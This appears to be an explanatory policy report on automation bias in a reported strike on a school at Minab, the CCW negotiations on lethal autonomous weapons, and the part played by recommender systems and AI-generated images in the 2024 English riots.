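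### Why several approvals can fail together

The New Indian Express reports that the target seems to have passed several human reviews and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. This agreement is reassuring only if the reviewers had separate reasons for their confidence.

Suppose three reviewers each look at fresh evidence and each notice a wrong label 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three instead consult the same database, where the building is listed as a "naval facility", the chance that they all miss the error is close to 100%. The lawyer may apply the law perfectly to a building wrongly recorded as a barracks. This is a common-cause failure like the ones in the robotaxi fleets, except that here people failed because they relied on the same record.

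Automation bias makes people less likely to look for other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the instruments were reliable.

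The 59% result matches Minab more closely. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated information may have taken the lack of a warning to mean the information was sound.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task closer to military work. In some versions of the task, participants received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make some users more likely to trust AI too much, though the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't follow anyone through training.

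Neither experiment used serving officers or put lives at stake. Professionals may be more careful than students, but they also work when they are exhausted and under orders to hurry. The experiments show that this kind of error is common and can be large, but not how much it contributed to the Minab strike, because nobody knows what the same staff would have done without Maven.

### What the law requires

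International humanitarian law already requires more than approval. Amnesty International explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, including gathering up-to-date intelligence, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Amnesty also faults Iran for having a school next to a military compound, because states must keep civilians away from such sites as far as they can.

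The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* reports that, in the mission's view, the failure to update the database and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". The mission argued that the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian and recklessly went ahead. It also found that the US aimed at the building, but this doesn't mean that anyone knew it was a school.

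The finding isn't binding, and Washington did not answer the mission's requests for information. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as reported, addresses the evidence about the database. The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this, because recklessness depends on what the planners knew and which checks they skipped. For example, US doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for this strike.

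### A rule that asks only for human approval

As far as the public record shows, a rule requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing at Minab. Cooper says that people keep the final authority over what to strike, and nobody has produced evidence that a machine launched this attack. But a person can sign off on a strike without having the time to doubt the target, the evidence to check it or the standing to refuse.

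A more useful rule would require specific checks before the signature. For any fixed target, it could require someone to look at an image taken within, for example, the past three months. Amnesty International has a commercial satellite image of the school from 1 December 2025, 89 days before the attack, that shows people in front of the building and fresh paint on its grounds and walls. The rule could also require checking the target against a source that doesn't draw on the targeting database. Software could do some of this work, and some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

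Commanders would object that this takes time, and that they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. That objection is serious for a missile launcher that may move within the hour, but weaker for a building that had stood in the same place since at least 2013, especially in a war that went on for months. A rule could allow exceptions for urgent targets and require commanders to record the reason for each exception.

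Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody studies the effects of strikes afterwards, because without that a military can't know whether its tools are helping. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. Diplomats in Geneva are still debating how to define autonomous weapons, but a ban limited to those weapons would not cover systems like Maven as long as a person approves each target.

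## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. On 21 November 2026 they extended the talks by two years to develop an "instrument", which may or may not be binding. Most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty immediately, but under the rules of the talks any one country can block a decision.

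### A convention that needs everyone's consent

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Anews explains that the convention's detailed rules are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

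The convention has 128 parties, among them the US, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. The advantage of consensus is that the countries most likely to use a weapon have to accept the rules on it. But those countries also have the most to lose from strict rules, and any one of them can block a proposal.

Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, reported that Russia, the US, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations that a majority of states wanted at the previous review conference, in December 2021. The conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022.

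Delegations have also spent a lot of time on definitions. In September 2025 they were still arguing about whether a "lethal" weapon includes one used only to injure people or damage objects, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts had only 30 days of formal meetings to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", wording that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

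### The November 2026 conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama brought a proposal to launch negotiations to the Seventh Review Conference, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an AP report. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties.

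In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, had also backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Support there has been high for years, with 161 votes for a resolution on these weapons in 2024 and 156 in 2025, when five states voted against. The latest demand is stronger than that of the 2025 resolution, which, as the General Assembly passed it, only asked the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but it can't order the parties to negotiate.

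At the conference, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed on "develop" instead, according to the conference president, Julien Thöni. AP gives the verb as "elaborate". The US and Russia opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, while campaigners counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

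The new mandate gives the expert group these tasks:

- In 2027 and 2028 it will develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures.
- In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol.

The 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", but only for "possible measures". The parties could not agree then on an instrument with a deadline and a recommended legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

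Both descriptions seem fair. The mandate doesn't settle which weapons to ban, how strict the limits on the others should be, or whether any of the rules will be legally binding. The parties will still need consensus in 2028, and the mandate gives neither the US nor Russia a new reason to agree.

### Which weapons the rules would cover

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person has specified what kind of target it should look for.

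The group refined this in September. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets is therefore covered even if it mainly flies under a pilot's control.

The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a category of target. If officers pick out a particular column of tanks for a drone to attack, people have chosen the targets, and the definition apparently doesn't apply. The definition does apply if they tell the drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia would be hard to classify, because a person reportedly chose the site and software chose what to hit there.

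### Bans and limits

Most supporters of a treaty want what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, set out its version in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It supports the experts' text as a basis for negotiations but wants to make it stricter:

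| Issue | December 2025 draft | ICRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Banned | Banned |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | Banned |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | Only objects that are military by nature |
| Area, duration and number of attacks | Limited | Limited |
| Supervision | Responsible chain of command; people can switch the weapon off, or it disables itself | Keep these measures and make them compulsory |

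The unpredictable weapons include any that attack in ways their users couldn't foresee. For instance, a drone might keep learning during a mission and gradually classify more kinds of vehicles as military trucks. Under the December draft, a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through this kind of learning. After the experts adopted their final text in September, France listed limits on such changes among the points missing from it.

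The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. Even a weapon that recognised enemy uniforms perfectly could kill a wounded or surrendering soldier, whom the law protects. The ICRC also expects police forces and armed groups to get hold of these weapons.

Objects that are military by nature include tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a military target while it carries troops, but it may be taking children to school by the time the weapon finds it. A tank's status is much less likely to change.

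The limits on area and time are easier to justify with numbers. Suppose software mistakes a share f of civilian vehicles for tanks, and r civilian vehicles pass through its search area each hour. Over t hours, the expected number of mistaken identifications is

f × r × t.

If f is 1 in 1,000 and r is 30, the weapon encounters 10 civilian vehicles in a 20-minute mission and makes 0.01 mistakes on average. In a two-day mission, it encounters 1,440 and makes about 1.4 mistakes. Ten times as much traffic would raise that to about 14. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage even if the software is far less accurate than its tests suggested. By September, though, the wording under discussion no longer included this limit, and the ICRC and several countries asked for it to be restored.

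A Ukrainian drone maker described a test near Chasiv Yar in which drones attacked whatever they found. That would break the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. So would many of the uses that armies want most, since much of the fighting in Ukraine is against infantry. This is probably a large part of why the ban is so hard to agree on.

The experts' text also became weaker as the deadline approached. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring illegal systems. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, and the chair feared "should" would weaken existing obligations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

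### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The law already imposes three duties on anyone planning an attack. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify targets, which was at issue in the Minab strike, and to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm.

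Suppose a drone finds an army fuel truck parked beside a market. Recognising the truck satisfies distinction, and software may be good at that. Proportionality is harder to judge, because it depends on how many people are at the market and how badly the enemy needs the fuel. The same attack might be lawful at 3 a.m. but a crime at noon, when the market is busy. Precaution might require the attacker to wait an hour until the truck drives off.

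A camera can count people, but it can't measure how much the fuel matters to next week's offensive. A commander would have to judge that before launch, and the judgement holds only while circumstances stay roughly as expected. This is a better argument for short missions in small areas than for banning all autonomous weapons. A system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea, for example, may never come near a civilian.

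### How much control is enough

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Hardly anyone in Geneva argues for no human control at all, but governments disagree about what the phrase requires. It could mean that a person must watch the weapon throughout and be able to stop it, or only set it up carefully and then let it run.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Singapore objected to the stricter reading at the September session. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no human could usefully intervene. Israel argued that the phrase "human judgment and control" encouraged people to think it meant continuous supervision, and preferred "control and human judgment". The experts adopted that wording, and control can be direct or indirect.

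In response to Singapore's problem, the ICRC says people must be able to control a weapon's effects, though the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. An officer who sends a drone against tanks in an empty valley for 20 minutes controls its effects fairly well without intervening again. If the officer releases it over a city for two days, nobody could follow everything it detects, so even a stop button wouldn't give the officer enough control.

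This standard is workable only if the limits are compulsory. Bangladesh's delegate worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Canada said at the same session that it didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, while the ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon. The change of word order from "human judgment and control" therefore matters less than whether an officer must set any limits.

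### Who is responsible for a machine's choice

Panama told the experts that human control was necessary partly to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. The argument is that a war crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine doesn't have, and that the commander didn't choose the victim and the programmer knew nothing about the battle. So a machine could do something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, and nobody could be convicted.

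The usual reply is that the commander chose to launch the weapon. Under the December draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure that individuals are accountable.

Three invented cases help to test this reply. In the first, an officer sends a drone into a town knowing that it often mistakes civilians for soldiers. The officer has acted recklessly, and the drone's role is no excuse. In the second, the manufacturer has faked the test results, so the manufacturer is to blame instead of the officer. In the third, honest engineers tested the drone well and a careful officer used it within its limits, but it still hit a school bus because of an odd reflection. Probably nobody has committed a crime in that case.

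The same is true when an ordinary missile breaks a fin and lands on a house. The state may still owe compensation, and the law has always accepted that some deaths in war are accidents. So the claim that nobody can be responsible for a machine's choice is too strong. It is more convincing to say that the longer a weapon runs alone and the less anyone understands its software, the more deaths will look like accidents, because fewer people could have foreseen them. If a drone leaves no record of its mission, it is even harder to tell an accident from a crime.

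Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either, as the aftermath of the Minab strike shows. After the September session, France said the experts needed to do more work on how accountability would operate in practice.

### The American and Russian objections

The US accepts that the law of war covers autonomous weapons and thinks governments should work out how existing rules apply. It told the experts that the phrase then in the draft, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", was a new term and not a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In September the US asked for more detailed work on the existing rules and for countries to voluntarily share how they follow them.

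This position is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, so a ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects adds little new law. The ICRC itself wants its extra provisions partly so that the text "does not merely restate" existing rules. But this doesn't rebut the case for those provisions, because nothing in current law specifically stops an army from sending a drone to hunt people, and general duties leave each army to decide whether its drone is good enough to meet them.

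The Pentagon issued its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. The Pentagon can change the policy without a vote in Congress, and it binds no other country. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

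Russia goes further than the US. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. He added that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm that the law of war aims to prevent.

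The idea that autonomy can spare civilians has some merit. Software doesn't panic or seek revenge, and a system that intercepts missiles over a city saves lives. But Russia offered no evidence in that statement, and its drones had killed three people at a petrol station two months earlier. Rules could also preserve the benefit. Even the ICRC's version would allow autonomous air defence against missiles, because they are military by nature.

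### Why compliance is hard to check

Autonomy is harder to inspect than missiles or warheads, which can be counted or measured, because it is largely a matter of software. Two drones with the same body, camera and computer can differ only in a setting that determines whether they wait for a pilot to confirm a target or attack as soon as they recognise one. An army could show inspectors a drone that requires confirmation and change the setting later the same day.

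The experts' definition helps a little, because inspectors would only need to show what a drone can do, not which mode it used in an attack. But it also makes the category very wide. If a software update can enable a drone to choose targets, almost any drone with a good onboard computer could become an autonomous weapon with one update. The limits on area and duration are even harder to check, because an officer sets new ones for each mission.

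Inspectors would need to see the code, and governments are unlikely to allow that. Türkiye said for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. It also rejected the report as a step towards a binding treaty. These objections are partly commercial, but they also have a military basis. An enemy who knows how a drone recognises tanks can disguise tanks from it.

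Physical evidence can help after an attack, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could also require weapons to keep a protected record of who launched them, what limits were set, and which targets they selected. But the state that owns the records would have to agree to hand them over, and many drones destroy their own computers when they explode. The chair's summary of the September elements mentions no inspection system.

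Weak verification is a reason to expect some cheating, but not a decisive argument against having rules. Much of the law of war has no inspectors either. When it works, it relies on military training, prosecutions and the political consequences of getting caught.

### The landmine precedent

Governments that cannot get a weapon banned under the convention can negotiate a ban outside it, as they did with landmines. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban themselves, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Another group of countries later banned cluster munitions in the same way.

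The ICRC's proposed ban borrows from that treaty. It would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording close to the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. A mine is, in a sense, a very simple autonomous weapon, since it attacks without anyone choosing the victim.

The comparison with landmines has limits. Governments can count stored mines and watch them being destroyed, but they can't verify a software setting that way. Many armies had also come to see mines as dispensable, whereas they increasingly see autonomous drones as essential. The most powerful countries, the US, Russia and China, never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

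Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum. Several governments oppose moving the talks, including South Africa, which wants negotiations but fears that rival processes would deepen the divisions. The 163 votes in October would be more than enough to start negotiations in the Assembly, where no country has a veto. The US and Russia could still refuse to sign the result, as they did with the landmine treaty.

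## The English riots of 2024 and the spread of false claims online

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife murdered three young girls in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. Over the following days people rioted in towns and cities across the country, and some attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. A false story about the killer had spread on social media before the first riot, partly through the platforms' own software. It is much harder to establish how much violence the story caused.

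### From a false name to riots

Within hours of the attack, people online claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati", according to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The name was made up, and the killer was born in Cardiff. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law stopped them from publishing much more because the suspect was under 18 and faced a trial. The Commons Home Affairs Committee later concluded that the lack of information had left room for false claims to spread.

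The first riot broke out in Southport on the evening of 30 July, after police had rejected the name. By the next day, violence had spread to other towns. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to identify the suspect, but the riots continued. On 4 August a crowd attacked a hotel in Rotherham while asylum seekers were inside. In several cases police forces were unprepared for the level of violence, according to the BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*.

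By 5 August police chiefs had decided to move officers around the country. They had 6,675 public order officers on duty on 10 August, the busiest day, and the threat had subsided by 19 August. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, gives these figures in *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*. By late January 2025 police had made 1,804 arrests, including 147 of children, some as young as 11, and had charged 1,071 people.

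The figures for how widely the false story spread are less reliable. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher, told the science committee that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so a user who scrolls past ten such posts adds ten impressions, whether or not they believe the posts or live in England. The committee also cites a potential reach of 1.7 billion people for the false name, about 25 times the population of the UK. That figure adds up the followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, so it counts many people repeatedly and includes others who never saw the name. The same report also gives a count of only 420,000 views for the name.

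### Recommender systems

AI could have contributed by promoting the false story in people's feeds, repeating it in search and trend features, and generating images during the riots.

A recommender system is software, usually based on machine learning, that decides which posts each user of a platform sees and in what order. It typically predicts how likely the user is to react to each post and puts the posts with the highest scores first. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the score is

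(chance of a like) + 10 × (chance of a reply).

Suppose a user has a 3% chance of liking a careful police statement and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The statement scores 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. If the same user has a 2% chance of liking a post with the false name and a 2% chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and appears well above the police statement. Some replies may come from people pointing out that the name is false, but the formula counts those too, so they help to spread the false claim.

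The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that it had received "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommender systems, played a key part in driving the violence. The rest of its report does not support so strong a claim. Elsewhere the committee says that little is known about how these systems work internally, and that researchers struggle to show a clear causal link between recommendations and harm. It asked several companies to outline their systems. Meta supplied some written detail and TikTok an infographic, while X had published part of its code in 2023. The committee considered this inadequate and asked the government to fund independent research into how far the systems spread harmful posts, which suggests that the existing evidence was not overwhelming.

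The 155 million impressions have not been compared with the number an unranked feed would have produced. Some came from people who followed the accounts that posted the claims and would have seen them anyway. Only the companies could work out how many of the rest came from recommendations.

There is still good reason to think the ranking contributed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said the riots showed that "algorithmic recommendations" can help drive divisive narratives, according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launches inquiry into social media* (2024). Ranking by engagement also tends to favour shocking claims, as the example shows. The companies replied that harmful posts drive away advertisers and that they design their systems to reduce exposure to such posts.

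The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that posts by certain right-wing figures could have earned X £27,976 a day in advertising during the week after the attack. That sum is tiny for a large platform and would be a poor motive for encouraging a riot. X, Meta and TikTok all denied profiting from the unrest. But a platform can contribute to a riot without anyone at the company wanting one, because a system that ranks posts by expected engagement will keep doing so on the day of a murder unless somebody steps in.

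Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned the committee against blaming social media alone. He compared X to a carrier pigeon and asked whether anyone would blame the pigeon for the message. The comparison works for WhatsApp, where the sender chooses who gets a message, but less well for a ranked feed, which can show a post to thousands of strangers who seem likely to react to it.

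Rioters also coordinated in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp. Recommender systems had little to do with the messages in these groups, although they may have helped people find the groups.

### Trend lists and search suggestions

There is better evidence that platforms' own features repeated the false name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, told the committee that the name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and in TikTok's "Others searched for" suggestions. Users could therefore come across it without following anyone who had posted it. These features also leave out any warning in a post that the name is unconfirmed, and suggest only that many people are interested in it.

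TikTok acknowledged this. It said it removed the name from its suggestions on the evening it appeared and from its search results the next day, and that it would have liked to act faster. Its staff had been concentrating on videos.

How many people first learned the name this way is unknown. It is debatable whether a trend list counts as AI, since a program can list the terms whose use is rising fastest without machine learning. This hardly matters to a regulator, because the effect is the same.

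### AI-generated images

Generative AI probably had the smallest part in starting the riots. The central false claim was a name and a sentence about asylum, which anyone could have typed without AI.

The clearest evidence concerns two images, probably AI-generated, that people posted in support of the riots. One showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, and the other showed Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler. Meta had decided that neither broke its rules. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, overruled it and expressed strong concerns about Meta's ability to moderate hateful and violent images.

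These images may have encouraged people who already supported the violence, but they don't explain how it began. The website Channel3Now published the false name alongside genuine police statements, and one analyst suspected from the look of its articles that it was using generative AI to gather material. Police and researchers also raised the possibility that foreign bots were involved, which is a separate question from what the platforms' own systems did.

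Generative AI is much better and cheaper now than it was in 2024. A witness told the committee that a system for producing tailored disinformation could cost as little as $400. After a future attack, a convincing fake video of the attack or of an arrest could appear within the hour, so generative AI could play a larger role than the minor one it played in 2024.

### Did the posts cause violence?

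The false story came before the riots, but that doesn't prove it caused them. The murders could have caused both. People who were frightened and angry about the murders may have shared rumours and also rioted, and might have rioted without the rumours.

The strongest study of this problem is about Germany. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) covered 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, from January 2015 to early 2017. It examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, including 2,226 cases of damage to refugee homes, 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks.

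The researchers measured how much hostility was circulating each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They measured each area's exposure by the share of its population that was active on that page. They found that in weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in areas where a larger share of people used the page.

This could just mean that areas with many AfD supporters are more hostile to refugees. So the researchers looked at what happened when people couldn't use Facebook. Facebook had several major outages across Germany, and hundreds of local internet failures cut off individual municipalities. These breakdowns had technical causes unrelated to refugees.

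Suppose a tense week normally adds three attacks in a group of areas with high Facebook use and one attack in a similar group with low use. The extra two could be due to Facebook or to some other difference between the areas. If an outage happens in another tense week and each group has only one extra attack, Facebook is the more likely explanation, because an outage doesn't change what residents think of refugees.

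That is broadly what Müller and Schwarz found. During outages, attacks no longer rose more in high-use areas when there were more anti-refugee posts. They got similar results when they measured Facebook use by how many people followed the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread that appeals to people across the political spectrum. AfD posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, didn't predict attacks on refugees. The link between anti-refugee posts and attacks was also weaker in weeks when events such as the European football championship dominated the news.

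The design is clever, but the local outages provide less evidence than their number suggests. Municipalities averaged about 0.007 incidents per week. At that rate, 300 week-long local outages would coincide with only about two incidents, though outages in large cities would coincide with more. The national Facebook outages affected everyone, but they occurred in only about nine of the 111 weeks. According to the 2019 abstract, outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), the published version, omits that phrase from its abstract and concludes that social media can spread violent crime by enabling extreme views to spread.

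The study claims only that Facebook can carry existing hatred to people who may act on it, not that it creates the hatred. An outage also removes everything on the platform at once, including ranked feeds, private messages and event pages, so the study is evidence about access to Facebook and can't show whether the same posts would have been less dangerous in a simple chronological feed. An arson attack by a few people at night also differs from a riot, where many people join in because a crowd is already there.

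Experiments can isolate the effect of how a feed ranks posts, but they measure attitudes because nobody can ethically run an experiment on riots. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,250 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts up or down their feeds if they expressed hostility to political opponents or democratic norms. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

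In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed moved some political opinions to the right but had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

So ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but the average change is small or undetectable over a few weeks. This is weak evidence about riots in either direction, because a riot needs only a few hundred people in a town, and an average across thousands of ordinary users reveals little about them.

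### Poverty, distrust and local grievances

The main rival explanation is that the riots had local and political causes, and that social media mostly displayed existing anger. HMICFRS concluded that no single factor caused the disorder. The main reasons it listed included deprivation, austerity and the economic downturn, government decisions on migration and asylum, and falling trust in the police.

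The inspectorate found no conclusive or compelling evidence that any particular group had planned and coordinated the riots. Most rioters lived locally, and many had no previous convictions for disorder. Police had dealt with serious disorder in several parts of the country since 2021, but still rated the national threat as "low" in spring 2024.

The inspectorate also cites a report by the Children's Commissioner for England, who spoke to children about why they had joined in. Many described a split-second decision, curiosity or the thrill of the moment, and others wanted to get back at the police. The commissioner concluded that these conversations did not support the idea that online misinformation or racism had drawn young people into the violence. These first-hand accounts are useful evidence, but children made up only about 8% of those arrested, and a teenager who joined a crowd out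 of curiosity may not know what had brought the crowd together.

Poverty and distrust explain where people rioted better than when, since Rotherham was just as poor the week before the murders as the week after. The false story doesn't explain the locations well, because people could read it anywhere and most towns had no riot. The murders explain much of the timing, and the posts probably explain some of how quickly anger over one crime led to attacks on mosques and asylum hotels many miles away. The inspectorate took a similar view, writing that the volume and speed of online content "served as a call to arms for large groups of disillusioned people".

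The timing also limits how much of the violence the invented name can explain. Some of the worst of it came after the media had identified the real suspect. Some rioters may not have believed the correction. For others, the name probably mattered less than a broader hostility to migrants and Muslims, which correcting the name would not have removed.

These explanations are compatible with the German study, in which the same posts were associated with more attacks in some places than in others. But the inspectorate relied mostly on interviews and documents, largely from the police. It didn't test its list of causes statistically, so it can't show how much deprivation mattered compared with what people read online.

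### Why responsibility is hard to assign

Suppose a man with 200 followers reads the false name, believes it and posts it. A recommender system shows his post to 50,000 people. One of them goes to a protest the next day and throws a brick at a police officer.

The person who threw a brick, the man who posted the false name and the engineers who built the app's ranking system all contributed to the riots, but only the brick thrower clearly committed a crime. The law can deal with someone who chose to commit an assault. The man who posted the name made an honest mistake, and hardly anyone would have seen his post without the ranking system. The engineers had never heard of Southport and wanted people to spend more time on the app.

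Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular act. Removing almost any single post about Southport would not have prevented the riot, because thousands of other people were posting the same thing, but the posts together may have made a large difference. Unrest over job losses, as in the port example, can raise a similar difficulty.

Some people who post online are much easier to blame than others. Courts jailed people who had used social media to urge attacks on asylum hotels. Police also arrested an X user on suspicion of knowingly spreading false information about the Southport attacker, but prosecutors did not charge the user because there was too little evidence.

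Unlike the other two groups, the platforms can act on thousands of posts at once. Ofcom considered their response uneven. Meta said it had removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and 12,000 for hate speech, while TikTok and X each reported acting on tens of thousands of items. Nobody can judge these numbers without knowing how many such posts there were or how many people saw them before the platforms acted.

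X relies partly on Community Notes, user-written corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate checked 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts during the unrest and found a note on one of them. Waiting for agreement may make corrections fairer, but it works poorly when a false claim can spread across the country in an evening.

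### What the Online Safety Act could have done

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It lets Ofcom demand information from platforms and penalise those that fail in their duties, but many of those duties were not yet in force when the riots began. Ofcom has been able to enforce the duties on illegal content since 17 March 2025.

If the whole Act had applied in July 2024, platforms would have had to assess the risk of illegal posts, maintain systems for finding them and remove them quickly once alerted. The Act treats the main kinds of content in the riots very differently:

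| Content | What the Act requires for adult users |
|---|---|
| A call to burn down a hotel | Swift removal once the platform knows about it |
| A post that stirs up racial hatred | The same, if it meets the legal definition |
| The false name, from someone who believes it | Nothing |
| The false name, from someone who knows it is false and intends serious enough harm | The sender may have committed an offence, but the platform can rarely tell |
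| A hostile but lawful post about migrants | Nothing |
| A trend list that repeats the false name | No specific duty to remove it |

Baroness Jones, the minister responsible for online safety, argued that the Act would have made a "real" and "material" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee thought it would have made little difference to the misleading content that drove the violence. The minister's argument applies to the first two rows of the table, and the committee's applies to most of the others. When asked, Meta, TikTok and X could not tell the committee how the Act would have changed their response.

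Neither Ofcom nor the police can themselves remove a post, even an illegal one. HMICFRS expected the Act to have "little or no bearing" on the real-time effects of posts during fast-moving disorder, because a post can do harm almost as soon as it appears. The inspectorate wanted the police to publish accurate information faster. Police chiefs answered that they "cannot and should not regulate social media", according to Police Professional's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*.

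The Act is also weak on generative AI. The minister told the committee that the Act covers it, but Ofcom said the legal position of chatbots was not entirely clear. The rules on illegal content cover an AI-generated picture only if the picture itself is illegal.

The committee recommended requiring platforms to show false claims to fewer people, but not delete them, once fact-checkers have identified them. This restricts speech less than removal does, and it targets the distribution of posts, which the platforms control. Some witnesses pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which can require large platforms to change how they rank content in a crisis.

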